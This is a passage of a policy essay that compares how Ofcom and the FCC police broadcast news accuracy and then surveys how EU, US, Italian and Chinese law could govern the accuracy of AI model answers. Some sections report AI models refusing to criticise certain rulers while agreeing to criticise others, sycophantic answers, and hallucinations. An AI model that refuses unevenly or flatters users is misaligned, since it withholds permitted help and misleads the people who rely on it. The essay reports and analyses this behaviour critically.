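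Ofcom accepted the judgment and dropped similar cases. In May 2025 it proposed extending the rule to news in any kind of programme. Review worked roughly as it should, because a judge corrected the regulator's misreading of its own code and the regulator then consulted publicly on a new rule. But the process was slow, and the judgment came 21 months after the first of the two broadcasts.

### Is Ofcom too lax or too strict?

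Critics who find Ofcom too lax point to its handling of climate coverage. Ofcom received more than 1,200 complaints about such coverage between 2020 and 2025 and upheld none, according to *The Guardian*. It also declined to investigate a late 2025 GB News interview in which President Trump called climate change a hoax. Ofcom's fines are also small. GB News lost £42 million in the year to May 2023, so a £100,000 fine would hardly change its owners' plans.

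GB News called its fine an attack on free speech. Steyn argued that Ofcom had punished him for an opinion about public data, but the High Court rejected his case in 2024. Such critics also worry that producers will avoid making some programmes for fear of a ruling.

Both sides have a point, because Ofcom has been strict about how news is presented and lenient about whether it is accurate. All five rulings of March 2024 were about who was reading the news, and none required proof that any of it was false. A regulator that wanted AI assistants to be truthful would put accuracy ahead of presentation.

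### Why the FCC seldom found distortion

The FCC's distortion policy requires proof from outside the broadcast that the broadcaster meant to mislead, such as internal memos, which few complainants can obtain. Barrett, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Petition for Special Relief*, counted eight findings of distortion between 1969 and 2019, only one after 1985. Most involved staged or invented events, such as fake kidnappings. Raphael (2001), in *The FCC's broadcast news distortion rules*, called the policy "largely symbolic".

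Daniel Suhr, whose Center for American Rights filed the complaints that the FCC later revived, thinks this understates the policy's force. His *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check* cites five cases between 1969 and 1999 in which distortion contributed to action against a licence. Three of the broadcasters lost their licences, though all had also committed other violations. In the most political case, from 1975, the owner of Star Stations had ordered his staff to favour his preferred Senate candidates, although Suhr notes that the stations never broadcast anything false.

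That last detail helps his argument about precedent, but it makes the policy look worse as a model for accuracy, because the FCC punished a station for its owner's intent to slant the news even though the station's facts were right.

Since 1992 the FCC has also had a narrower rule against hoaxes, under which it can fine stations. The rule covers false information about a crime or catastrophe, and applies only if the station knew the information was false, could foresee substantial public harm, and caused that harm. Barrett and colleagues, who include seven former FCC commissioners from both parties, argue that the rule makes the distortion policy unnecessary.

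### CBS and the *60 Minutes* interview

In October 2024 CBS broadcast different parts of the same answer by Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate, on *Face the Nation* and *60 Minutes*. Broadcasters routinely shorten answers, but the Center for American Rights complained of news distortion. FCC staff dismissed the complaint on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office. The same day they dismissed the Center's complaints against ABC and NBC. They also dismissed a petition against a Fox station in Philadelphia, which had been filed over the false election claims in the Dominion case.

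Trump promoted Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, to chairman. Within days Carr's FCC revived the complaints against CBS, ABC and NBC, but not the one against Fox. The Fox case was arguably different because the false claims had aired on Fox's cable channel, not on the Philadelphia station. But only the Fox petition could cite a court's finding of falsehood.

CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval for an $8 billion merger at the time (Techdirt, *Former FCC Officials Push To Kill Dated 'News Distortion' Rule*, 2025). The executive producer of *60 Minutes* resigned in April 2025, writing that he could no longer make independent decisions. In July, Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the interview. The FCC approved the merger later that month, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias, though the agency had not found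 that CBS distorted anything.

### Pressure over Jimmy Kimmel

On 15 September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night comedy show on ABC, criticised how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two days later Carr said on a podcast that companies could "find ways to take action on Kimmel" or there would be "additional work for the FCC". He added that this could happen "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended the show within hours and lifted the suspension on 22 September.

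Some Republicans objected. Senator Ted Cruz called the threat "dangerous as hell", according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). In November Barrett and colleagues asked the FCC to repeal the distortion policy. Carr replied on social media, "How about no", and accused them of having supported its use against conservatives.

### Eight licences called in early

In a sketch on 23 April 2026, Kimmel joked that the First Lady had the glow of "an expectant widow". Two days later there was a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner. On 27 April Trump described the joke as a call to violence and demanded that ABC fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days.

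None of the licences was due to expire before December 2028, and one ran until August 2031. Before that week, the FCC had not called in a licence early for more than half a century. It had never done so for all of a network's own stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

The FCC's stated reason for the early review concerned employment, not news. Since March 2025 it had been investigating whether Disney, which owns ABC, discriminated in hiring and promotion under its diversity programmes. The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) attributes the early review to incomplete answers from Disney, the latest of which had arrived a week before the order. It adds that the stations could keep broadcasting throughout the review and any appeal.

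Carr's broader defence is that broadcasters get free frequencies in return for serving the public interest, a bargain the Supreme Court accepted when it upheld the fairness doctrine. *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) reports a television interview in which Carr said broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people" for airwaves worth billions of dollars. The investigation also began more than a year before Kimmel's joke, so Carr didn't invent it in response.

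But the bargain doesn't settle who decides what is in the public interest. In July ABC chose not to show a presidential address live on its main channel. During the speech, Trump called for the network to lose its licences, and Carr then said the FCC would consider ABC's decision in its review, although the decision had nothing to do with hiring.

ABC has described how the pressure affected its programmes, though as a party to the case it had reason to stress the harm. In February 2026 the FCC began asking whether *The View*, a daytime talk show, should have to offer rival candidates equal time. No candidate appeared on the show between then and August. ABC said it had passed over several possible guests and dropped clips it would otherwise have shown. It had also answered more than 600 requests from the FCC and handed over 13,000 pages. In one request, the FCC asked for the political donations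 of presenters and staff.

### No ruling to appeal against

In June 2026 FCC staff dismissed the former commissioners' petition in an unpublished letter, which became public only because the petitioners had asked a court to make the agency respond. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Gomez on Media Bureau Summary Dismissal of Petition* (2026) that this kept the matter from the courts, since only decisions of the full Commission can be appealed. She also wrote that broadcasters had been asking her office which topics were now too risky to cover.

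In September the federal appeals court in Washington refused to force the FCC to act on news policy because the petitioners had not shown that they lacked other ways to seek relief, according to Law360's *D.C. Circ. Denies Bid To Force FCC Action On News Policy*.

The Fox case suggests how slow those other ways can be. FCC staff dismissed that petition in January 2025, and in October 2026 the challengers were still asking the court to make the full Commission review it. The court told the FCC to respond (Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*), and the agency asked the court to reject the request. So a complaint that might hurt the president's critics stayed open for almost two years while one that might hurt a friendlier broadcaster stayed closed, and the Commission held no vote on either that anyone could appeal.

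### The warning about fabricated polls

Two weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, FCC head Brendan Carr wrote that stations reporting "fake polls" were guilty of news distortion or broadcast hoaxes. Rowe (2026), in *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*, attributes the warning to fabricated polls from an outfit called Wedgewood Polls.

Carr's complaint was reasonable as a criticism of journalism. A newsroom should check who conducted a poll before reporting it, and Ofcom could treat a failure to do so as a breach of due accuracy. But neither American rule applies, because a station fooled by a fake pollster did not set out to deceive anyone, and its report was about a poll, not a crime or catastrophe. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Brendan Carr* argues that stations have a constitutional right to report polling data even if it proves inaccurate.

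### The injunction

ABC sued on 18 August 2026. Judge Loren AliKhan declined ABC's request for a hearing within a week and heard the case on 6 October. On 25 November she ordered the FCC to stop the early review while the case continued.

To win at this stage, ABC had to show that it would probably prove retaliation. The FCC argued that the case belonged in an appeals court, and that ABC had to prove the review would not have happened without hostility to its speech. AliKhan found that ABC had met its burden and wrote, "This is not a close case." She thought it "no coincidence" that the review began the day after Trump's post (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She also found that the possible loss of a licence was enough to frighten an ordinarily firm broadcaster into silence.

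The judge refused ABC's wider request for an order against any formal or informal threat to its editorial decisions. ABC had not said what those future threats might be, according to *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026). So Carr may still post warnings. The FCC called the injunction "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law", and a higher court could agree.

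### Five tests for a body that judges AI answers

Suppose a president calls an AI assistant's answer about unemployment a lie, and the next day a public body opens an inquiry into the company that made the assistant. Whether the public should worry depends on five things, and the British and American broadcasting regulators differ on these more than their founding laws suggest.

| Test | Ofcom | FCC, 2025–2026 |
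|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Ministers, after an advisory panel has interviewed candidates for chair | The president, with the Senate's consent; the president alone picks the chair |
| Who may start a case? | Any viewer, or Ofcom itself | Any viewer, or the FCC; the chairman revived dismissed complaints |
| What evidence does it need? | The broadcast and its context | Outside proof of intent, but only for a finding |
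| How severe is the penalty? | Usually a published ruling, sometimes a fine, very rarely loss of the licence | Findings are rare, but the threat is loss of the licence |
| How fast can a court intervene? | 11 months after the ruling in the GB News case | 7 months after the order in the ABC case |

Politicians choose the leaders of both regulators, so political appointment alone can't explain the difference between them. Cross-party approval isn't a sufficient safeguard, since President Biden renominated Carr in 2023. It would help to give members staggered fixed terms, bar governments from dismissing them over a ruling, and let an appointments panel veto candidates. The regulator's leader also shouldn't control which cases it opens.

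An enforcer that can choose whom to investigate can do a lot of damage without ever issuing a ruling. Singling out one developer would be much harder if most cases came from a random sample of questions that the body put to every large assistant. In the unemployment example, officials would have to ask all the assistants the same question and act on every wrong answer. Sampling can miss a rare but dangerous falsehood, so the public should still be able to complain, and politicians could complain through the same public channel. The body should publish its reasons for opening, closing or reviving a case.

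The FCC's strict standard protected stations from adverse findings but not from investigations, which need little proof to open. Before demanding any documents, an enforcer of accuracy rules for AI assistants should therefore have to produce the disputed answer, the evidence against it, and the results of putting the same question to other assistants. It should then request only material that bears on the error, such as logs and test results. If the error concerns an unemployment figure, for example, it should not ask about an engineer's political donations.

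If an assistant's permission to operate is worth $10 billion to its developer, avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is worth up to $100 million, and changing a few answers about the president costs almost nothing. A regulator that could withdraw permission would therefore seldom need to do so. Fines should instead follow a published scale with a cap, and a false statement should never put the whole product at risk. The regulator should also have no say over the company's mergers or government contracts, since the CBS case suggests how easily one approval can become a condition of another. But low caps could let a rich company pay and carry on, as Ofcom's critics say of GB News. Linking the fine to revenue and to the measured error rate would reduce that problem without bringing back the threat of closure.

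AliKhan ruled 99 days after ABC sued, which is quick for a court, but the midterm elections had taken place three weeks earlier. The injunction couldn't restore anything ABC had left out of its election coverage. Delay did less harm in the GB News case because the channel faced only an unfavourable ruling on a website in the meantime. A law for AI could suspend any penalty until a judge had reviewed it, and guarantee a hearing within two weeks when a company presents evidence of retaliation. It should also let people appeal against decisions by staff, including decisions to do nothing. Developers would use these rights to stall, so the regulator would need one power that took effect at once. It could make a company correct or withdraw an answer that could get someone hurt, such as a wrong drug dose, while an answer about unemployment could wait for the judge.

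## Public regulation of what AI assistants say

Ofcom decides whether news bulletins are accurate, but no Western regulator does the same for ChatGPT's answers. Western rules mostly concern how developers test their models, what they advertise and what they tell officials. A developer could comply with nearly all of these rules even if its assistant gave a voter the wrong closing time for the polls. Chinese officials come closer to judging the answers themselves, but they judge them for political loyalty as well as accuracy.

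### Accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 expressly requires accuracy only of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers. The Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy, but according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its instructions must state that level and how the maker measured it.

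These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards for judging compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply from December 2027 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

A general-purpose assistant is not high-risk just because people rely on it. A company that builds a recruitment tool on one of OpenAI's models will have to state how accurate the tool is, but OpenAI won't have to do the same for ChatGPT.

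Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must record how they tested a model and what they found, and show this record to officials on request, but they don't have to make it public. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble includes the spread of false content among those risks (the European Commission's *Recital 110*), but a preamble creates no duty by itself.

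Developers who sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion" of people's beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't cover an unintentional error, such as a wrong date. The code mentions a tendency to "hallucinate" only as one possible source of risk, and false content only as one example to consider.

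A developer could therefore consider hallucination and decide that it isn't a systemic risk. The developer would have a fair argument, because the code treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, and weaker models usually make more mistakes. An official could reply that a capable model does more damage when it is wrong, since more people use it and believe it.

The code is stricter once someone gets hurt. If a developer learns or has good reason to suspect that a wrong drug dose given by its model led to a death, it must report this within 10 days. It has 15 days to report serious harm to health.

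Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act and must show by other means that it does. A newspaper outside IPSO, by contrast, is not bound by IPSO's rules. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It began by asking companies about security, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*.

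### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT has counted as a "very large online search engine" in EU law since 31 August 2026. The European Commission gave it that status under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

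OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the obligations that follow from ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists the risks OpenAI must assess and reduce: the spread of illegal content, and harm to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits, open some data to researchers and publish a record of its advertisements. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

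Falsehood isn't itself a listed risk, so it matters only where it contributes to one. Wrong poll closing times are a risk to elections, so OpenAI would have to consider how often ChatGPT misleads voters and take reasonable steps, such as relying on the electoral authority's website. The Commission recommended that step to large platforms and search engines in 2024. But the Commission would judge OpenAI's precautions as a whole, not penalise one wrong answer. An inflated claim about a fridge's efficiency would probably fall outside the law's risk rules.

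The Commission has used these powers over chatbot errors before. In May 2024 it ordered Microsoft to supply information about the AI features of its Bing search engine. Kroet (2024) reported that the Commission suspected these features might have broken the law, and that hallucinations were among its reasons. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* links the suspicion to risks for public debate and elections, but adds that such a request doesn't prejudge what comes next.

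The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. The rules should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but they may not apply when ChatGPT misinforms her while discussing whom to vote for, according to Politico reporting described by The Next Web. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest the rules could still cover such conversations, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems" and the chat function is arguably one. Their reading makes more sense if the aim is accuracy, because the narrower reading would give OpenAI stricter duties when ChatGPT looks up a fact than when it answers from memory, even though answering from memory is riskier.

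Access to data could matter more than the fines. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. The right to collect public data is less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because ChatGPT's replies are private.

### Careless speech

None of these rules targets everyday inaccuracy, but in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose one that would. They call the problem "careless speech": answers that sound plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. The idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars from people who don't care whether what they say is true. On this view, language models are "incidental truth tellers" because they are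 right only when their training happens to make the right answer likely.

Wachter and colleagues worry more about small errors and oversimplifications than about obvious fabrications. Suppose an assistant tells a million students that one assassination caused the First World War. The answer defames and injures nobody, and no single student has much reason to complain, but over the years such answers may leave people with a cruder understanding of history. Laws on harmful speech focus on identifiable victims, so they don't cover this kind of gradual harm.

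The three researchers, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found few. These duties mostly bind particular professions, sectors or public bodies, seldom private companies, and many are too vague to enforce. The most promising precedent they found was a German case about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" when people typed a businessman's name. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for such suggestions, though normally only after someone had told the company about them.

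Wachter and colleagues want developers to have a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with reliable evidence and draw on a wide and representative range of sources. The public would help decide what this means through open, democratic processes.

The German precedent supports only part of this, because it protects named people who complain, and the students have no such claim. A duty to "minimise" is also hard to enforce without a measure of what developers should minimise, and Wachter and colleagues accept that the harm is not easy to measure. The negligent-falsehood standard is more precise, but it would miss careless speech that misleads through a selection of true facts.

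Requiring AI assistants to use representative sources could conflict with accuracy, because a popular source can be wrong. Somebody would also have to decide which sources count, and a government might insist on including its own broadcaster. Consulting the public is a limited safeguard, because a majority can be mistaken about a fact or hostile to a minority's account of it.

Wachter and colleagues also doubt that technical fixes can be enough, because developers would need something like a complete body of agreed truth to remove every error before release. But a duty to minimise errors doesn't require developers to remove them all.

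### What the First Amendment allows

American legislators could not simply copy such a duty, because the First Amendment protects many false statements. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under federal law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law. The government can punish particular harmful kinds of falsehood, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, but not falsehood in general.

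The Supreme Court has not decided whether an assistant's answers are speech. A developer can argue that it expresses itself by choosing how the model responds, much as an editor does by choosing articles. It can also argue that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. Opponents argue that nobody chose the words, so the answer is the output of a product. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

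Even if the developer had no rights as a speaker, the users' right to receive information would probably defeat a general ban on false answers. A narrow rule is more likely to survive. In 2018 the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. But an assistant can give the wrong closing time for the polls without anyone intending to mislead voters, so a rule for assistants would have to go further and cover unintentional errors.

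### "Truth-seeking" models for federal agencies

The government has more freedom as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the first principle requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty. This is a sensible standard of accuracy, and it is a duty of truthfulness rather than honesty.

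The White House budget office issued instructions for applying the order on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, Government Executive (2025) reported, and the instructions also cover existing contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) sent guidance to its purchasing staff in May. Agencies must get enough information from a supplier to tell whether its model complies, and how much they ask for depends on the supplier's role (Federal News Network, *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools*, 2025). Agencies therefore rely heavily on the supplier's documents. The principles set no maximum error rate.

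The neutrality principle is easier to abuse. It bars developers from intentionally building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. That exception is useful because it lets developers keep viewpoints they disclose. But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so the buyer has already taken a side on what counts as bias. A supplier that fails to comply can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

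None of this formally affects what ChatGPT tells the public. But a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone, and then the government's preferences as a customer would also affect the answers other users get. If an agency used contracts to punish a company for the answers its public product gives, the company could argue that the government was using its purchases to control speech outside the contract, which the Supreme Court has restricted.

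### The attempt to override state laws

American states have begun to regulate some kinds of false statements by AI systems. Since January 2026, California has barred these systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading developers about "sycophantic and delusional" answers and asked for safeguards such as outside audits.

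The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws by statute. The executive order can't override state laws by itself, so each one stays in force until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

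One of the order's arguments is that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results in order to treat groups equally. A state could write a law that did this, and a truthfulness regime should not allow it. But most testing and disclosure rules don't require anyone to change a true answer, so the argument is no reason to override those rules.

### Consumer agencies and claims about accuracy

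The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. This power is legally secure because false advertising has little First Amendment protection. However, it mainly covers a company's claims about its product rather than an AI assistant's statements about the world.

Workado, for example, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that in tests on ordinary writing, the tool was 53% accurate. In August 2025, the FTC's final order barred Workado from making such claims without evidence. Texas brought a similar case in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state attorney general thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a penalty.

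These cases show how a published error rate can become enforceable. The agency only had to test one number, not decide what was true on every subject. But a developer that publishes no error rate gives the agency nothing to test, so this power gives developers a reason not to publish one unless another rule requires disclosure.

The FTC's independence is also in doubt. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That December the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. It cited the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. In 2026 the FTC still has power over deceptive claims, but how it uses that power depends a good deal on the president.

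Italy has applied consumer law to AI hallucinations. Its competition authority investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral, and NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. The authority reasoned that people need to know about hallucinations to decide whether to use such a product (BDK Advokati, *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*). DeepSeek replied that no developer knew how to eliminate hallucinations (GALA, *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*).

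The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on 30 April that it had closed all three cases without finding a breach. The companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows and clearer ones where customers sign up. If a company breaks its commitments, the authority could reopen the case and fine it up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

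The warnings are easy to enforce because an official can check for them by opening the app. Like other general disclaimers, they probably do little to improve accuracy. DeepSeek's more useful promise was to train its model to hallucinate less and to consult authoritative outside sources, and to report its progress to the authority (PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*). A target error rate would have let the authority judge whether the training worked.

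### Accuracy and loyalty in China

China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. An early draft required all generated content to be true and accurate, but the final rules require only that developers take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable. Developers must also uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that would undermine state power or national unity.

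A technical standard sets out how to test whether a model meets these duties. The developer must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks, which range from subverting the state to answers that badly contradict scientific common sense. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. A national version of the standard took effect in November 2025. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before launch.

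The two duties conflict when the truth is unwelcome. Suppose a user asks how many people the army killed in Beijing in June 1989. An accurate answer would give the range of estimates and explain why it is so wide. Declining to answer would be politically safe, so a developer that needs official approval will make its assistant decline.

China's standard has one idea worth copying, a limit on how often a model may refuse to answer. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of test questions on permitted but delicate subjects, such as Chinese history and politics. American broadcasters could avoid the fairness doctrine by ignoring controversial issues, and a limit on refusals would make it harder for AI assistants to do the same. Governments can use this kind of test as easily for party history as for drug doses, so a democratic government that adopted it would have to publish the questions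 after each round and let outsiders challenge them.

### Restrictions that cross borders

A government may affect assistants that it doesn't regulate. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published a study of how major AI models handle criticism of governments. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the models were more likely to refuse to criticise leaders and governments that restrict speech. Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

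The board warned that developers could spread illegitimate restrictions around the world, "intentionally or not". The cause can't be determined from the pattern alone. One possible cause is that training text from countries with censorship contains less criticism of their rulers. A developer might also make its model cautious in countries where insulting a king is a crime. Meta funds the board through a trust and competes with Anthropic, which is a reason to repeat the tests but not to dismiss them.

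An accuracy rule would not catch this pattern, because an assistant that refuses to write a pamphlet has stated nothing false. A tester could catch it by making the same request about many leaders and comparing the refusals. Regulators should publish any request they make to a developer about its assistant's answers, so that outsiders can tell whether a refusal comes from a government instruction or the company's own caution.

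### Rules on answers and rules on process

Regulators can set rules on outputs, which penalise false answers, or rules on process, which require developers to take steps that should make false answers rarer or easier to notice. Such steps include testing, publishing error rates, citing sources and correcting known mistakes.

| Rule | How an official checks it | How a developer could evade it | How a government could abuse it |
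|---|---|---|---|
| No false answers | Decides what is true in each case | Refuse or hedge everything | Punish unwelcome answers |
| Test before release | Inspects records, repeats the tests | Run easy tests | Demand tests of political loyalty |
| Publish error rates | Measures a fresh sample | Choose easy questions, or decline often | Choose questions that make a disliked company look bad |
| Cite sources | Opens the link and compares | Cite pages that don't support the claim | Issue a list of approved sources |
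| Correct known errors | Asks the question again | Block the whole subject | Demand "corrections" of true statements |

Output rules are the hardest to enforce, because officials have to judge errors one at a time. These rules also give a hostile government the most direct control over what assistants say. They are still worth having for a few subjects where a mistake is dangerous and the facts are settled, such as drug doses and voting procedures.

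Regulators can easily require testing, but inspectors can end up checking only that the paperwork exists. Published error rates are better because anyone can try to refute them. Suppose a developer declares that its assistant gets 2% of questions about welfare benefits wrong. If the declared rate is right, a regulator that asks the assistant 2,000 new questions of the same kind should find about 40 errors. If it finds 70, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator can penalise the developer for publishing a misleading figure without fining it for any particular answer. Someone still has to mark the answers, but they can check answers about benefit rules against an official text.

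Citations make errors easier for users to spot, though an assistant can accurately cite a page that is wrong. The regulator should therefore check only whether the page supports the claim, and leave the choice of source to the developer. A duty to correct is most useful to someone who has already found a mistake. It needs a safeguard, because a politician could demand corrections to hundreds of true statements, and a nervous developer would remove them all. Complainants should have to supply evidence, and the developer should be able to refuse and defend its answer before an independent body.

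Disclosure rules also have the best chance in American courts. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to take positions on disputed subjects. A state could more safely require a developer to publish how often its assistant gets drug doses wrong than how often it spreads "misinformation" about immigration.
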